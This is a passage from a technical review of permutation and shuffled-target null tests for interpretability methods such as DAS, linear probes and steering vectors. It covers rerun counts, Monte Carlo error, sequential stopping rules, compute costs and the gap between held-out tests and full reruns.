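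Makelov and colleagues also trained a DAS direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the source's answer for that pair, and that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on others. Reruns on shuffled targets would support this objection, since with only one pair to fit, DAS could probably produce an arbitrary city as easily as the right one.

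The two groups mostly agree about where GPT-2 stores the position of the repeated name. When Wu and colleagues repeated the DAS analysis, they found an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP layer. The groups disagree about effects that a patch creates through an otherwise inactive pathway. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues consider such effects misleading about how the model normally works.

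Rerunning DAS on mismatched answers wouldn't expose the MLP direction. The layer contains information about name position, and its dormant part can move the output, so DAS should easily do better on the real answers than on answers that follow no rule. Arbitrary relabeling would be a better test, because DAS could probably connect name position to "dog" and "give" in the same way. The whole-layer patch already gives a strong hint without any retraining, since copying everything in the MLP layer from the source slightly strengthens the model's original answer.

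## Number of reruns, cost and cheaper substitutes

The smallest p-value a test can give is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of reruns. Nineteen reruns can therefore reach 0.05, 99 can reach 0.01 and 999 can reach 0.001. Refitting a probe on stored activations 999 times takes little compute, but refitting a DAS map of a large model even 19 times may take more compute than the original project.

### How many reruns are enough

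With 19 reruns, p reaches 0.05 only if the real result beats all of them, so a single lucky rerun is enough to miss a real effect. Suppose the ideal p-value, the one that infinitely many reruns would give, is 0.03. The chance that none of 19 reruns matches the real result is 0.97^19, or 56 percent. More reruns make the outcome depend less on luck:

| Reruns | Smallest p-value | Standard error if the ideal p-value is 0.05 | Chance of reaching 0.05 if the ideal p-value is 0.03 |
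| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 56% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 82% |
| 199 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 92% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.007 | over 99.9% |

The third column is the Monte Carlo error, the uncertainty that comes from using a finite number of reruns. It is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/B)

where p is the ideal p-value. Two researchers who each use 199 reruns could easily get 0.04 and 0.06 from the same data. The test is still valid in both cases, since the limit on false positives holds for any B. But estimating an ideal p-value of 0.05 to within a tenth of its value takes about 1,900 reruns, and an ideal p-value of 0.01 takes about 9,900.

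Estimating the share of the effect that the null reproduces takes far fewer reruns than estimating a precise p-value. In Vicidomini's test of a truth direction, the null AUCs had a standard deviation of about 0.046, judging by their mean and 95th percentile. Twenty reruns would have estimated their mean to within about 0.01, and the share, which was 20 percent, to within 2 or 3 percentage points. When a search takes a lot of compute, 20 reruns can give a good estimate of the share but only a crude p-value.

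Testing many sites separately requires even more reruns. With 100 sites and the simplest correction for multiple tests, each site needs a p-value of 0.0005, which takes at least 1,999 reruns. Taking the maximum over sites in every run gives one p-value for the whole map, so 19 or 199 reruns are enough. However, that p-value applies to the best site, not to each site.

### Three budgets

If one fit of a logistic probe on stored activations takes a second, 199 reruns at 32 layers take 1.8 hours.

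Scoring a steering vector requires running the model with the vector applied. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 100-token prompt in a model with 8 billion parameters takes 1.6 trillion operations. A GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second processes 200 test prompts in 1.6 seconds. Scoring 199 class-mean vectors at 32 layers would then take 2.8 hours, or five times that if the search also tries five strengths. If each vector is instead trained for 500 optimization steps on batches of eight prompts, the reruns take nearly five days.

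Tanyel and Ayvaz report running times for DAS on models of up to a billion parameters. They trained directions at every region of the sentence and every second layer, and a map for one task took between 0.01 and 5.4 hours, with a median of 0.6. Each map included nine trained directions per site, only three of which used the usual DAS loss, so rerunning ordinary DAS should take less time than they report.

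Wu and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on one A100 GPU to train Boundless DAS at a single site in Alpaca. They used three random seeds and reported the best, so each rerun would also need three seeds.

| Search | One run | 199 reruns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic probes at 32 layers | 32 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Class-mean steering vectors at 32 layers | 51 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Optimized steering vectors at 32 layers | 35 minutes | 4.8 days |
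| DAS map in a small model (Tanyel and Ayvaz) | 36 minutes | 5 days |
| Boundless DAS at one site (Wu and colleagues) | 4.5 hours | 37 days |

All the experiments on Alpaca together took roughly two weeks on 16 GPUs. Repeating them 199 times on the same GPUs would have taken more than seven years, and repeating them 19 times would have taken about nine months. Newer GPUs are faster, but sweeps have also grown. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They trained a subspace at two points in each of 32 layers, for three variables, four tasks and every number of dimensions up to 8 or 16. This took 9,216 DAS runs, so repeating the sweep 199 times would take about 1.8 million runs.

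### Stopping when the result is clear

In 1991, Besag and Clifford proposed a rule that saves reruns when the real result is unimpressive. As *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (2024) describes it, the researcher picks h and M in advance, then stops once h reruns match or beat the real result or after M reruns, whichever comes first. If the h-th match comes at rerun ℓ, the p-value is h/ℓ. If the researcher reaches M first, the usual formula applies.

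With h = 10 and M = 199, stopping early always gives the same decision at the 0.05 level as a fixed test with 199 reruns. The fixed test rejects the null hypothesis only if at most nine reruns match the real result, so once a tenth does, the rest can't change the decision. When the null hypothesis is true, stopping there takes an average of 39 reruns. Chaibub Neto and colleagues used 10,000 shuffles to get a p-value of 0.58 for their voice classifier. With h = 10, they would probably have stopped after about 17.

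*CircaFMM* (2026), a method for finding daily rhythms in gene activity, applies this rule and refits its search on every simulated data set. When it stops early, it uses (h + 1)/(ℓ + 1), which is also safe because it is slightly larger than h/ℓ.

Researchers have to fix the stopping rule before they start the reruns. A researcher who computes the ordinary p-value after 19 reruns, stops if it is 0.05, and otherwise checks again after 39 will reject a true null hypothesis 6.2 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Further checks raise this rate more.

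Besag and Clifford's rule also does little for strong results, which need nearly all M reruns. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, developed a test that can stop early in either case. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each rerun, bets on whether it will match or beat the real result. If L of the first t − 1 reruns have done so, then under the null hypothesis the next one will with probability

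(L + 1)/(t + 1)

The bets pay fair odds at that probability, so the gambler can't expect to make money if the null hypothesis is true. The chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is then at most 5 percent. The researcher can check the gambler's wealth after every rerun and reject the null hypothesis at 0.05 as soon as the wealth reaches 20 dollars. One divided by the highest wealth so far is a valid p-value whenever the researcher stops, even if the stopping point wasn't planned.

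A gambler who stakes everything on the real result winning has t + 1 dollars after t wins, so 19 wins in a row are enough. One loss wipes out everything. A more cautious strategy bets as if each rerun had a small fixed probability q of matching the real result, and its wealth after t reruns with L matches is

(t + 1) × binom(t, L) × q^L × (1 − q)^(t−L)

With q = 0.01, this reaches 20 after 25 reruns if none matches the real result. If one of those 25 does, reaching 20 takes 60 reruns in total, and if two do, 104. Detecting a strong effect therefore takes about 25 reruns, only six more than the minimum, and one unlucky rerun no longer prevents a significant result. If the result is unclear, the researcher can also decide later to continue, which the earlier sequential methods don't allow.

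*Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) extends the betting approach to many hypotheses at once. In a DAS map, each site could have its own bet, and the researcher could stop training at sites where many reruns have already matched or beaten the real result. This doesn't work when the statistic is a maximum over the map, because every rerun then needs a score from every site. Betting also can't produce a p-value below 1/(t + 1) after t reruns, since the bet grows to at most t + 1 times its starting stake even if no rerun matches the real result.

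### Fitted tails

A researcher with 50 reruns can also fit a curve to their scores and use its tail to estimate a smaller p-value than counting the reruns allows. Lipiński and Szurmak did this with a bell curve for their steroid models. The estimate depends on the shape of the curve, and the scores a search produces usually don't follow a bell curve.

In the earlier example of 32 independent layers and 100 test prompts, the best layer reaches 70 percent accuracy by chance in about 1 in 1,000 reruns. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives a probability of about 1 in 20,000, which is 20 times too small, because the distribution of the best of 32 scores has a longer tail on the right than on the left.

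A better method fits only the upper tail, for example the highest 10 percent of several hundred reruns. It usually fits a generalized Pareto distribution, which has one parameter for the scale of the tail and another for how fast it thins out. Extreme-value theory supports this choice for many distributions, but only far enough into the tail, where there are few reruns to fit. The method is reasonable when the real result is slightly above the best rerun, but risky when it is far above. A p-value from a fitted tail doesn't keep the exact limit on false positives, so the ordinary p-value should be reported with it.

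### Training many directions at once

For some probes, nearly all the work is the same for every shuffle. A ridge probe fits the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty λ. If H holds the training activations and H_test the test activations, its test predictions are

H_test Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)^(−1) y

where y is the list of training labels. The expensive part, the inverse, doesn't contain y. The researcher can compute it once and apply it to 200 shuffled copies of y together, as with class-mean directions. The results are identical to those of 200 separate fits. If the real search tuned λ on the labels, each shuffle has to choose its own λ, and if the folds depend on the labels, it also needs its own inverse.

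DAS reruns can share less computation, because each direction produces a different patched state. But the network's weights are frozen, so the source states and all activations below the patched layer are the same in every run. For a patch at layer 24 of 32, a rerun can start from stored states and compute only the last eight layers. The GPU can also train several directions in one large batch, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did with four training objectives.

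This is valid as long as the directions don't affect one another, so each needs its own random start, optimizer state and stopping rule. With gradient clipping, a common training setting that shrinks the gradient whenever its total length is too large, one direction with a large gradient would slow down all the others.

### Smaller searches and warm starts

Shrinking the search is valid if the real targets get the same smaller search, so T_0 has to come from it too. Feucht and colleagues found that the largest number of dimensions usually worked best. A similar study could therefore use only that number and search every fourth layer, which reduces 9,216 DAS runs to 192. The 199 reruns would then take about four times as many runs as the original sweep, instead of 199 times as many. The p-value would apply only to the smaller search, but the researcher could still report the best result from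 the full search descriptively.

The test is too easy to pass if the reruns search less than the real run does. Suppose the real run keeps the best of ten random starts and each of 19 reruns uses one. If the targets are meaningless and the scores from all 29 starts are independent, the real run has the highest score with probability 10/29, so the test would give p = 0.05 about 34 percent of the time.

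Warm-starting the reruns, which means starting each one from the direction found on the real targets and taking a few more steps, causes a similar but less obvious problem. With no extra steps, this is the same as keeping the real direction and shuffling the labels, a test that pure noise can pass. Taking a few steps doesn't fix this. In the earlier example with two classes of 50 points drawn from the same 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the fitted direction separates the class means by about 6.3 standard deviations. The best direction for shuffled labels is nearly perpendicular to it, and a rerun that rotates only halfway there reaches a separation of 4.5, because cos 45° is 0.71. The null distribution is so narrow that the real labels would almost always give a larger separation than the reruns, even though those labels are meaningless.

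Starting a rerun from the trained direction can also raise the null, which may hide a real effect. A DAS direction trained on the real answers already separates the classes and influences the output, so a rerun with arbitrary words that starts there has an advantage over one that starts at random.

A warm start is harmless when the problem has a single optimum and every run reaches it, as with a logistic probe with an L2 penalty trained to convergence. For DAS, the safe option is to start all B + 1 runs from the same point, chosen without using the real targets. Feucht and colleagues start their subspaces within the main principal components of the training activations, which requires no labels. Another option is to train one direction on an extra shuffle of the targets and start every run from it, including the run on the real targets.

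### Predicting the largest effect from gradients

For patching, it is possible to estimate how large an effect DAS could find without training anything. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the effect as the change in z, the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. As in the worked DAS training step, let Δ be the source state minus the base state and g the gradient, now of z at the point halfway between them. Patching along a unit vector d then changes z to first order by

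(d·g)(d·Δ) = dᵀMd, with M = ½(gΔᵀ + Δgᵀ)

"To first order" means treating the rest of the network as linear. For many input pairs, M is the average of their individual matrices.

Because M is symmetric, the largest value of dᵀMd over all unit vectors d is M's largest eigenvalue, which therefore predicts the largest effect any single direction can have. The sum of dᵀMd over any complete set of perpendicular unit vectors is the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is also the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together have a negative effect.

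Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions. The inputs change the state by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is g = (1, 1). Whole-state patching changes z by g·Δ = 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the only direction in which the inputs differ. The matrix is

M = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0]

with trace 1 and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207. The best direction, about (0.92, 0.38), lies halfway between Δ and g. Patching along it moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), which raises z by 0.854 + 0.354, or 1.207. This direction gives up some of the first coordinate, where the inputs really differ, to move the second coordinate, which the inputs never change. Its larger effect comes from following the variable less accurately.

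For one input pair, the largest eigenvalue is

½(g·Δ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖)

The best direction's effect equals the whole-state effect only if the gradient g and the change of state Δ point the same way. If the angle between them is θ, the best direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect. The same formula holds approximately for many pairs at the readout, the final layer's state at the last token, when all pairs contrast the same two answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees there between the gradient direction and the average change of state. At that angle, the best direction should have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state. In each of the 13 models where the theory applies most directly, the prediction was typically within 2 to 6 percent of the largest effect they could find.

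### Changing only the objective

Copying the whole state from the source run at the readout reproduces the source's output exactly, so it has the full effect of switching the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this effect T. Anything above T changes the answer more than the source input itself does.

They trained DAS at the readout of 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks. They kept the random starts the same and changed only the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, DAS's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T across models. With a squared-error loss that penalized each pair's distance from its own full effect, DAS's effect was typically within 3 percent of T. A loss that compared the patched output probabilities with the source run's gave medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times T.

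Unsurprisingly, a loss aimed at T gives an effect near T. But the network, the data and the starting directions were the same each time, and the measured effect still differed by a factor of two or three. The size of a DAS effect therefore depends on the choice of loss as well as the network.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the effect grows, until the source's answer is almost certain. The direction also overshoots on new test pairs, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem. On held-out prompts about cities, people and objects, cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where at least one direction could exceed it.

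Sites inside the network usually carry only part of the full effect. In six small models, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. DAS trained with squared-error loss also had a larger effect than patching when the target was T, but ended up close to it when the target was the site's whole-state effect. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4 percent of T.

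Whole-state patching is therefore a low-compute first check before any reruns. The full comparison that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend takes at most five patched forward passes per test pair and no training. It tests whether an effect is larger than the network itself produces at that site, which a shuffled-target null doesn't test. But a DAS direction can stay below the whole-state effect and still work equally well with "dog" and "give", so the check doesn't replace arbitrary relabeling.

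### An approximate null without training

The same matrix could be used to approximate a null of arbitrary answer words, although no published study appears to have tried it. Changing the words changes g but not Δ, so each word pair needs a new M but no training. For one site, the procedure could be:

1. Choose 20 words, including the two real answers, that are about equally probable on these prompts before patching.
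2. For each pair of inputs, compute the gradient of every word's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). This takes 20 backward passes.
3. Assign one word to each class. The gradient of the log odds is the difference between the two words' gradients, so 20 words give 20 × 19 = 380 possible assignments.
4. Compute M for each assignment on the training pairs, take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as d, and compute dᵀMd on the test pairs.
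5. Find the rank of the real assignment among all 380.

The lowest possible p-value is 1/380, or 0.0026. The null hypothesis is that the real assignment is like a random one from this list.

If gradients were taken at the base state instead of the midpoint, the same 20 backward passes per pair would cover every layer and position, for a total of 8,000 passes over 400 training pairs. Training DAS once on the same pairs at 200 sites for 199 word assignments would take about 16 million.

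The theory also gives a rough estimate of such a null at one site. Suppose the gradient for two arbitrary words is as long as the real one but perpendicular to Δ, so that whole-state patching has no effect on them. The largest eigenvalue is then ½‖g‖‖Δ‖. For the real answers it is larger by a factor of 1 + cos θ, which is only 1.18 at the median readout angle, so arbitrary words would reproduce about 85 percent of the best attainable effect. This is consistent with the finding that meaningless words reproduce at least half to three-quarters of the DAS effect in CausalGym. Gradient length matters too, because a word pair with a gradient 20 percent longer than the real one would produce a larger effect than the real answers without any connection to the classes.

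There are several places where this approximation could fail:

- **Attention.** A patch can make later tokens attend more to the patched position, which a linear approximation captures poorly. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites inside the network, and that preventing changes in attention removed 85 percent of its effect there. Across sites, the predicted excess over whole-state patching had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the excess DAS achieved, and only 0.32 on questions about cities, people and objects.
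- **Output caps.** Gemma-2-9B limits its final logits with a curved function. The largest measured effect exceeded the prediction in 47 of 71 tasks, and in none once they removed the cap.
- **The training loss.** Raising "give" and lowering "dog" both increase the log odds, but cross-entropy barely rewards lowering a word that is already improbable. The eigenvalue would then overstate what DAS achieves with rare words, making the null too high. Tanyel and Ayvaz saw this effect on tasks where the base answer was always "ever", with a typical probability below 1 percent. DAS failed to exceed T in 27 of 112 such cases, even though some direction could.
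- **Larger subspaces.** For k dimensions, the prediction is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. At the readout, this sum often grew with k on the test pairs for tasks with many answers, but the growth didn't carry over from training pairs to test pairs.

A researcher could check the approximation by training DAS on about ten of the word assignments, spread from the lowest predicted effect to the highest. If the trained effects follow the predictions closely, including for the real answers, the computed null is probably good enough to decide whether a full set of reruns is worth the compute. If they don't, the p-value has to come from trained reruns.

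## Held-out tests compared with reruns

A held-out test needs only one trained direction, while a shuffled-target null needs dozens or hundreds, so many researchers report only a held-out score. That is enough for some probes, but for steering and patching it usually doesn't show whether a meaningless target would have worked as well.

### Three checks on the same split

Suppose a researcher has 40 prompts, each about a different city, 20 in Europe and 20 in Asia. The researcher fits a probe on half the prompts from each continent and tests it on the other half. The probe gets 16 of the 20 test prompts right, eight from each continent.

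The researcher can compare this held-out score with guessing. Twenty fair coin flips give at least 16 heads with probability 6,196/1,048,576, so p is 0.006. The calculation assumes that the test prompts are independent and were not used in the search.

Another option is a fixed-direction shuffle, which keeps the trained probe and shuffles only the test labels, so it requires no further training. There are 184,756 ways to label ten of the 20 test prompts European. In 2,126 of them, at least eight of the ten prompts that the probe classifies as European have that label, so p is 0.012.

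A rerun also shuffles the training labels, fits a new probe and scores it on the shuffled test labels. If the new probe's guesses behave like independent coin flips, about 0.6 percent of reruns will score 16 or more. In 199 reruns, one score that high would be typical, which would give a p-value of 2/200, or 0.01.

Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, explain how the last two checks differ. The fixed-direction shuffle tests whether one particular classifier is better than chance, while retraining tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier that is. Their null hypothesis is that the two classes have the same distribution. Because this concerns the data rather than one classifier, they recommend rerunning the whole procedure on each permutation, though they expected the two checks to give similar results and had no formal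 analysis.

The observed score is 16 in both checks, and only the null distribution differs. If the training set happened to produce a bad probe, that probe would probably fail both checks, even if a good probe exists.

The published version of *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) proves that both methods limit false positives. It suggests that retraining may be more powerful because its null scores can take more values. In the city example, the fixed probe always labels ten prompts European, so its score is even after any shuffle that keeps the classes equal. A score of 14 has a p-value of 0.089, and the next possible score, 16, has a p-value of 0.012. Retrained probes label varying numbers of prompts European, so they can also get odd scores, which lowers the p-value for 14 to about 0.058.

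These differences are small because the test prompts played no part in the search. If the researcher had instead trained a probe at each of 32 layers and picked the one that scored best on those same 20 prompts, shuffling the test labels for that probe alone would still give a p-value of 0.012. But if the layers are independent, the best layer would score at least 16 out of 20 in about 17 percent of full reruns on shuffled targets.

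The researcher can fix this problem without retraining by keeping all 32 trained probes, shuffling the test labels, and picking the best layer again after each shuffle. This accounts for the choice of layer as long as the test prompts influenced nothing else.

### The cost of splitting

Splitting a small data set leaves fewer prompts for finding the direction and fewer for testing it. Suppose a probe would classify 70 percent of new prompts correctly. With 20 independent test prompts, it needs 15 correct answers to beat guessing at the 0.05 level, and it has a 42 percent chance of getting them. With 40, it would need 26 and have an 81 percent chance of getting them.

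In 1975, the statistician David Cox calculated a similar loss for a search over several candidates, only one of which has a real effect. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) reproduces his results. Suppose there are ten candidates and the real effect is four times its standard error. Using 40 percent of the data to pick a candidate and the rest to test it gives a 64 percent chance of picking the right one and reaching significance at 0.01. Picking the best candidate on all the data and correcting for the choice among ten raises that chance to 82 percent. A shuffled-target null makes the same kind of correction when there is no formula for it.

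Cox also objected that two people who split the same data at random can reach different conclusions. Vovk split each of several simulated data sets 100 times and found that, for effects of medium strength, significance often depended on the split. Researchers can average p-values over many splits, but they have to double the average to get a valid p-value. Vovk recommends betting scores, which work like the gambler's wealth in Fischer and Ramdas's sequential test. The average of several betting scores is itself a valid betting score, so it needs no correction.

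Counting correct answers also wastes information, since a prompt that the probe barely gets right counts as much as one it gets right easily. Kim and colleagues measured the loss for Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier based on the difference between class means. For balanced Gaussian classes in high dimensions, training on half the data and counting correct answers on the other half takes about 1.8 times as many examples as testing the difference in means directly on all of them. (An earlier estimate, based on the approximate formulas in the 2016 version, was at least 6.3 times.)

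That earlier estimate comes from Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, who also simulated data sets of 40 examples in 23 dimensions. Tests of the difference in means detected real differences more often than tests of classification accuracy. For evaluating a classifier, Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend replacing ordinary cross-validation with a leave-one-out bootstrap, which repeatedly trains on examples drawn with replacement and tests on the ones left out.

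A researcher who has 40 prompts and only wants to know whether the activations differ between classes should not split the prompts into training and test sets, because recomputing the distance between class means on every shuffle uses all 40. A split is necessary to support the claim that a particular direction works on new prompts.

### Directions that generalize but fail the null

When prompts are independent and the statistic is accuracy, a held-out test and a row-level rerun nearly always agree, because the null distribution is centered near chance. They can disagree only if shuffled targets also produce directions that generalize.

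A direction trained on arbitrarily relabeled targets can also pass a held-out test. Suppose a DAS direction makes a model produce the right verb on 92 percent of new sentence pairs. The researcher retrains it 199 times with unrelated words in place of "is" and "are", and 60 of the reruns reach 92 percent on new pairs. The p-value is 61/200, or about 0.31, even though none of the directions overfit.

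Eftekharizadeh's cue direction predicted the cue on held-out questions with an R² of 0.95 but failed its scrambled-label null test. The excessive DAS effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found also appeared on test pairs.

Eftekharizadeh extends the argument to evidence that involves no learned direction. Copying activations from one run into another may change the output regardless of what they represent, so the control copies activations from a run with a different cue. A few components may also account for most of an effect because they matter for all text, so the control is another set of components with the same general importance.

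### Directions that beat the null but fail on new prompts

A direction can also pass every test on one data set because the labels in that data set also match another property. Suppose a model uses two perpendicular directions. One represents whether a statement is true. The other represents whether the statement is true or contains "not", but not both, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of truth and negation.

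If no training statement contains "not", the XOR of truth and the presence of "not" always has the same value as truth. A logistic probe then gives the truth and XOR directions equal weight, assuming the model represents both equally strongly. It classifies held-out statements without "not" perfectly, and shuffled-label reruns score far lower. But on statements with "not", the XOR is always the opposite of truth, so the two contributions cancel and accuracy falls to 50 percent.

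Shuffling the original labels cannot reveal this, because truth and the XOR have the same value for every statement in the data set. The researcher needs statements for which they differ.

Fabien, writing for the auditing organization SaferAI, tried to find such problems in a direction for gender in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. He trained the direction with a method much like one-dimensional DAS, using pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, of the form "She took" and "He took", which call for "her" and "his". Unlike ordinary probe directions, it also worked on harder sentences, such as ones about a person's favorite color, and on sentences in French.

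Fabien later added that the method worked much less well on ordinary web text with the names and pronouns swapped, and that removing the direction didn't consistently reduce gender bias on benchmarks. The French sentences were a much stronger test than more sentences beginning "She took" would have been, but they covered only the cases that one person thought to write.

Results also depend on the form of the output. Luo and colleagues repeated their steering procedure on new factual claims and tested it on 1,024 others. In Qwen3-14B, steering shifted the model's preference toward the right answers but didn't significantly increase the number of right answers. Three people also rated the models' free-form replies about 64 facts. When the simulated user was wrong, steering raised the share of replies that gave the correct fact by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but by only 2 points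 in Qwen3-14B.

Some probes pass both kinds of check. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained probes to classify whether a piece of evidence supports a causal claim, counts against it, leaves it unresolved or concerns a different question. The test set had 49 pairs of prompts with the same evidence but different questions, and each pair was based on a separate study. In one pair, the evidence was that sixth-grade math scores had followed similar trends in two groups of schools. This supports a comparison of sixth-grade scores but is irrelevant to a comparison of ninth-grade scores. A probe that responds only to the wording of the evidence gives both prompts the same label, so it gets at least one wrong.

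Across three models, the probes got 18 to 21 pairs completely right. Kong and Li then refitted each probe 1,000 times, each time randomly renaming the labels separately within every study scenario in the training set. This kept related prompts together but removed the labels' shared meaning across scenarios. All the p-values were 0.001. Kong and Li had fixed the layer, token position and penalty before testing, so there was no selection to repeat in the reruns. In one additional test, they did tune the penalty, and they tuned it again in every rerun.

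The test also used kinds of evidence that were left out of the training examples entirely, such as evidence about weak instruments. For Qwen2.5-7B, 21 pairs were still correct. This is a good reason to think the activations contain the information, though Kong and Li note that it doesn't show the model uses that information when answering.

### Dependent splits

A random split can make held-out accuracy misleadingly high or low. Researchers discussing XOR probes on an online forum found a case where it was too low. They scrambled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and trained probes on its activations for two sets of 1,500 statements about cities, using 80 percent of each set for training and the rest for testing. Some probes were right less than half the time on the test statements, though a useless probe should be right about half the time.

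The likely cause was that true and false labels were balanced within groups of related statements. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true, and a random split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. If both test statements are true, the training set has three true statements about India and five false ones. A probe that has learned only that statements about India tend to be false will get both test statements wrong.

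Such a probe has an average accuracy of about 28 percent. In 20 of the 45 possible splits, the two test statements have the same label and the probe gets both wrong. In the other 25, the training labels are tied and the probe gets one right, so the average is 25/45 × 50 percent. Averaging over many countries of this size makes the result more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 50 percent.

Shuffling labels across all rows would give the wrong null here, because it doesn't keep five true statements per country. The null scores would center near 50 percent, and a probe with a real score of 40 percent would look useless. Shuffling labels within each country preserves the balance and gives the correct null mean of 28 percent, so a score of 40 percent would be evidence of a signal.

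When related examples are split between the training and test sets, they raise accuracy if they share a label, as with recordings of the same voice, and lower it if their labels have to balance. Putting all the statements about a country in the same set prevents both effects. One participant in the discussion suggested drawing the training and test sets separately, with replacement, from all the statements. This removes the negative dependence, but some statements then appear in both sets, which can raise accuracy. With a larger data set of 10,000 generated texts, accuracies far below 50 percent no longer appeared.

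### Proof by contradiction

In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) developed a rerun test for biomedical data sets with many measurements from few sources, such as thousands of images from ten bacterial strains. They call it a stochastic proof by contradiction because, if few shuffles match the accuracy on the real labels, that result contradicts the assumption that the labels carry no information. Like Chaibub Neto and colleagues, they shuffle the labels of whole groups.

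They first tried it on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. They rotated only the digits 0 to 4 and wanted the network to use that rotation as its cue. The table shows results for their small convolutional network, followed by results on real bacteria. The microscopy rows use images of bacterial cells, and the Raman rows use measurements of how bacteria scatter laser light.

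| Task | Accuracy | p-value | Smallest possible p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, no rotation | 98.5% | 0.908 | 0.004 |
| Digits, 5-degree rotation | 98.9% | 0.728 | 0.004 |
| Digits, 10-degree rotation | 99.7% | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Microscopy, antibiotic resistance | 72.0% | 0.312 | 0.004 |
| Microscopy, Gram type | 76.1% | 0.340 | 0.008 |
| Microscopy, two species | 77.0% | 0.048 | 0.008 |
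| Raman, antibiotic group (best accuracy) | 80.1% | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| Raman, methicillin resistance (best accuracy) | 80.2% | 0.800 | 0.1 |

Without any rotation, the network's accuracy was almost perfect, but the p-value was 0.908 (the paper's text gives 0.9685, which leads to the same conclusion). The network could recognize individual digits, so it could learn any division of the ten digits into two classes. A 10-degree rotation made the real division slightly easier than nearly all the others. Accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so a researcher looking at accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the difference.

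A small vision transformer gave less consistent results, with a p-value of 0.004 at 30 degrees but 0.336 at 45 degrees. Wadduwage and colleagues suggest that this model is poorly suited to the rotation cue. Chance variation in training may also have contributed, since each run lasted only five passes through the data and the accuracies were close together.

On the microscopy images, about a third of the meaningless groupings did at least as well as the real ones for antibiotic resistance and Gram type, which classifies bacteria by their cell walls. The accuracies of 72 and 76 percent are therefore not evidence that the network detected either property, and it may instead have recognized the strains.

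Wadduwage and colleagues treat a high p-value as a sign that the model is untrustworthy or the signal is absent, but their own results show that this can be misleading. On the antibiotic groups, a simple network had a p-value of 0.105, while an improved version had 0.001 on the same data. The test for methicillin resistance had only ten possible labelings, so even a perfect classifier could not have reached 0.05, and the high p-value there is a reason to test more strains.

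Pretraining a network without labels and reusing it for every arrangement of the labels also reduced the computing time. For antibiotic resistance in the microscopy images, the time fell from almost 11 hours to about 23 minutes, including computing the features. The shortcut is valid because the pretraining never uses the labels, but accuracy on the real labels also fell from 80 to 72 percent, so the test applies to a somewhat different classifier.

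### When a clean test set is enough

The case against reruns is strongest for probes. A researcher can try a million directions on the training prompts without biasing the p-value from an untouched test set. The chance level is known, the test takes little compute, and the result concerns the direction the researcher will use. With thousands of independent prompts, the power lost by splitting the data hardly matters. Retraining the probe 199 times on shuffled labels would only confirm that they lead to chance accuracy.

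Held-out test sets are often less independent than they appear. A review by Kapoor and Narayanan, cited by Wadduwage and colleagues, documented data leakage in 294 papers. Researchers also tend to look at test scores while they are still choosing layers or data sets. A rerun can account for those choices if it repeats them.

Interventions have no known chance level. If a steering vector shifts held-out answers by ten points, testing on held-out prompts doesn't measure how far a vector optimized for a meaningless target would shift them, even if the prompts are perfectly independent. Reruns are therefore necessary to support claims that the model uses a direction in a particular way.

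The table shows which checks catch common faults.

| Fault | Similar held-out examples | Test labels shuffled, direction fixed | Whole search rerun | New templates or subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layer chosen by test score | No | Only if each shuffle chooses the layer again | Yes, if each rerun scans the layers | Yes, if nobody used the new examples to choose |
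| Leakage between related examples | No | No | Yes, if labels move by group before the split | Yes, if the groups are new |
| Confounded labels | No | Only by shuffling within levels of a known confound | Only by shuffling within levels of a known confound | Yes, if the confound is absent or reversed |
| Over-expressive search | No | No | Yes, with arbitrary relabeling | Sometimes |

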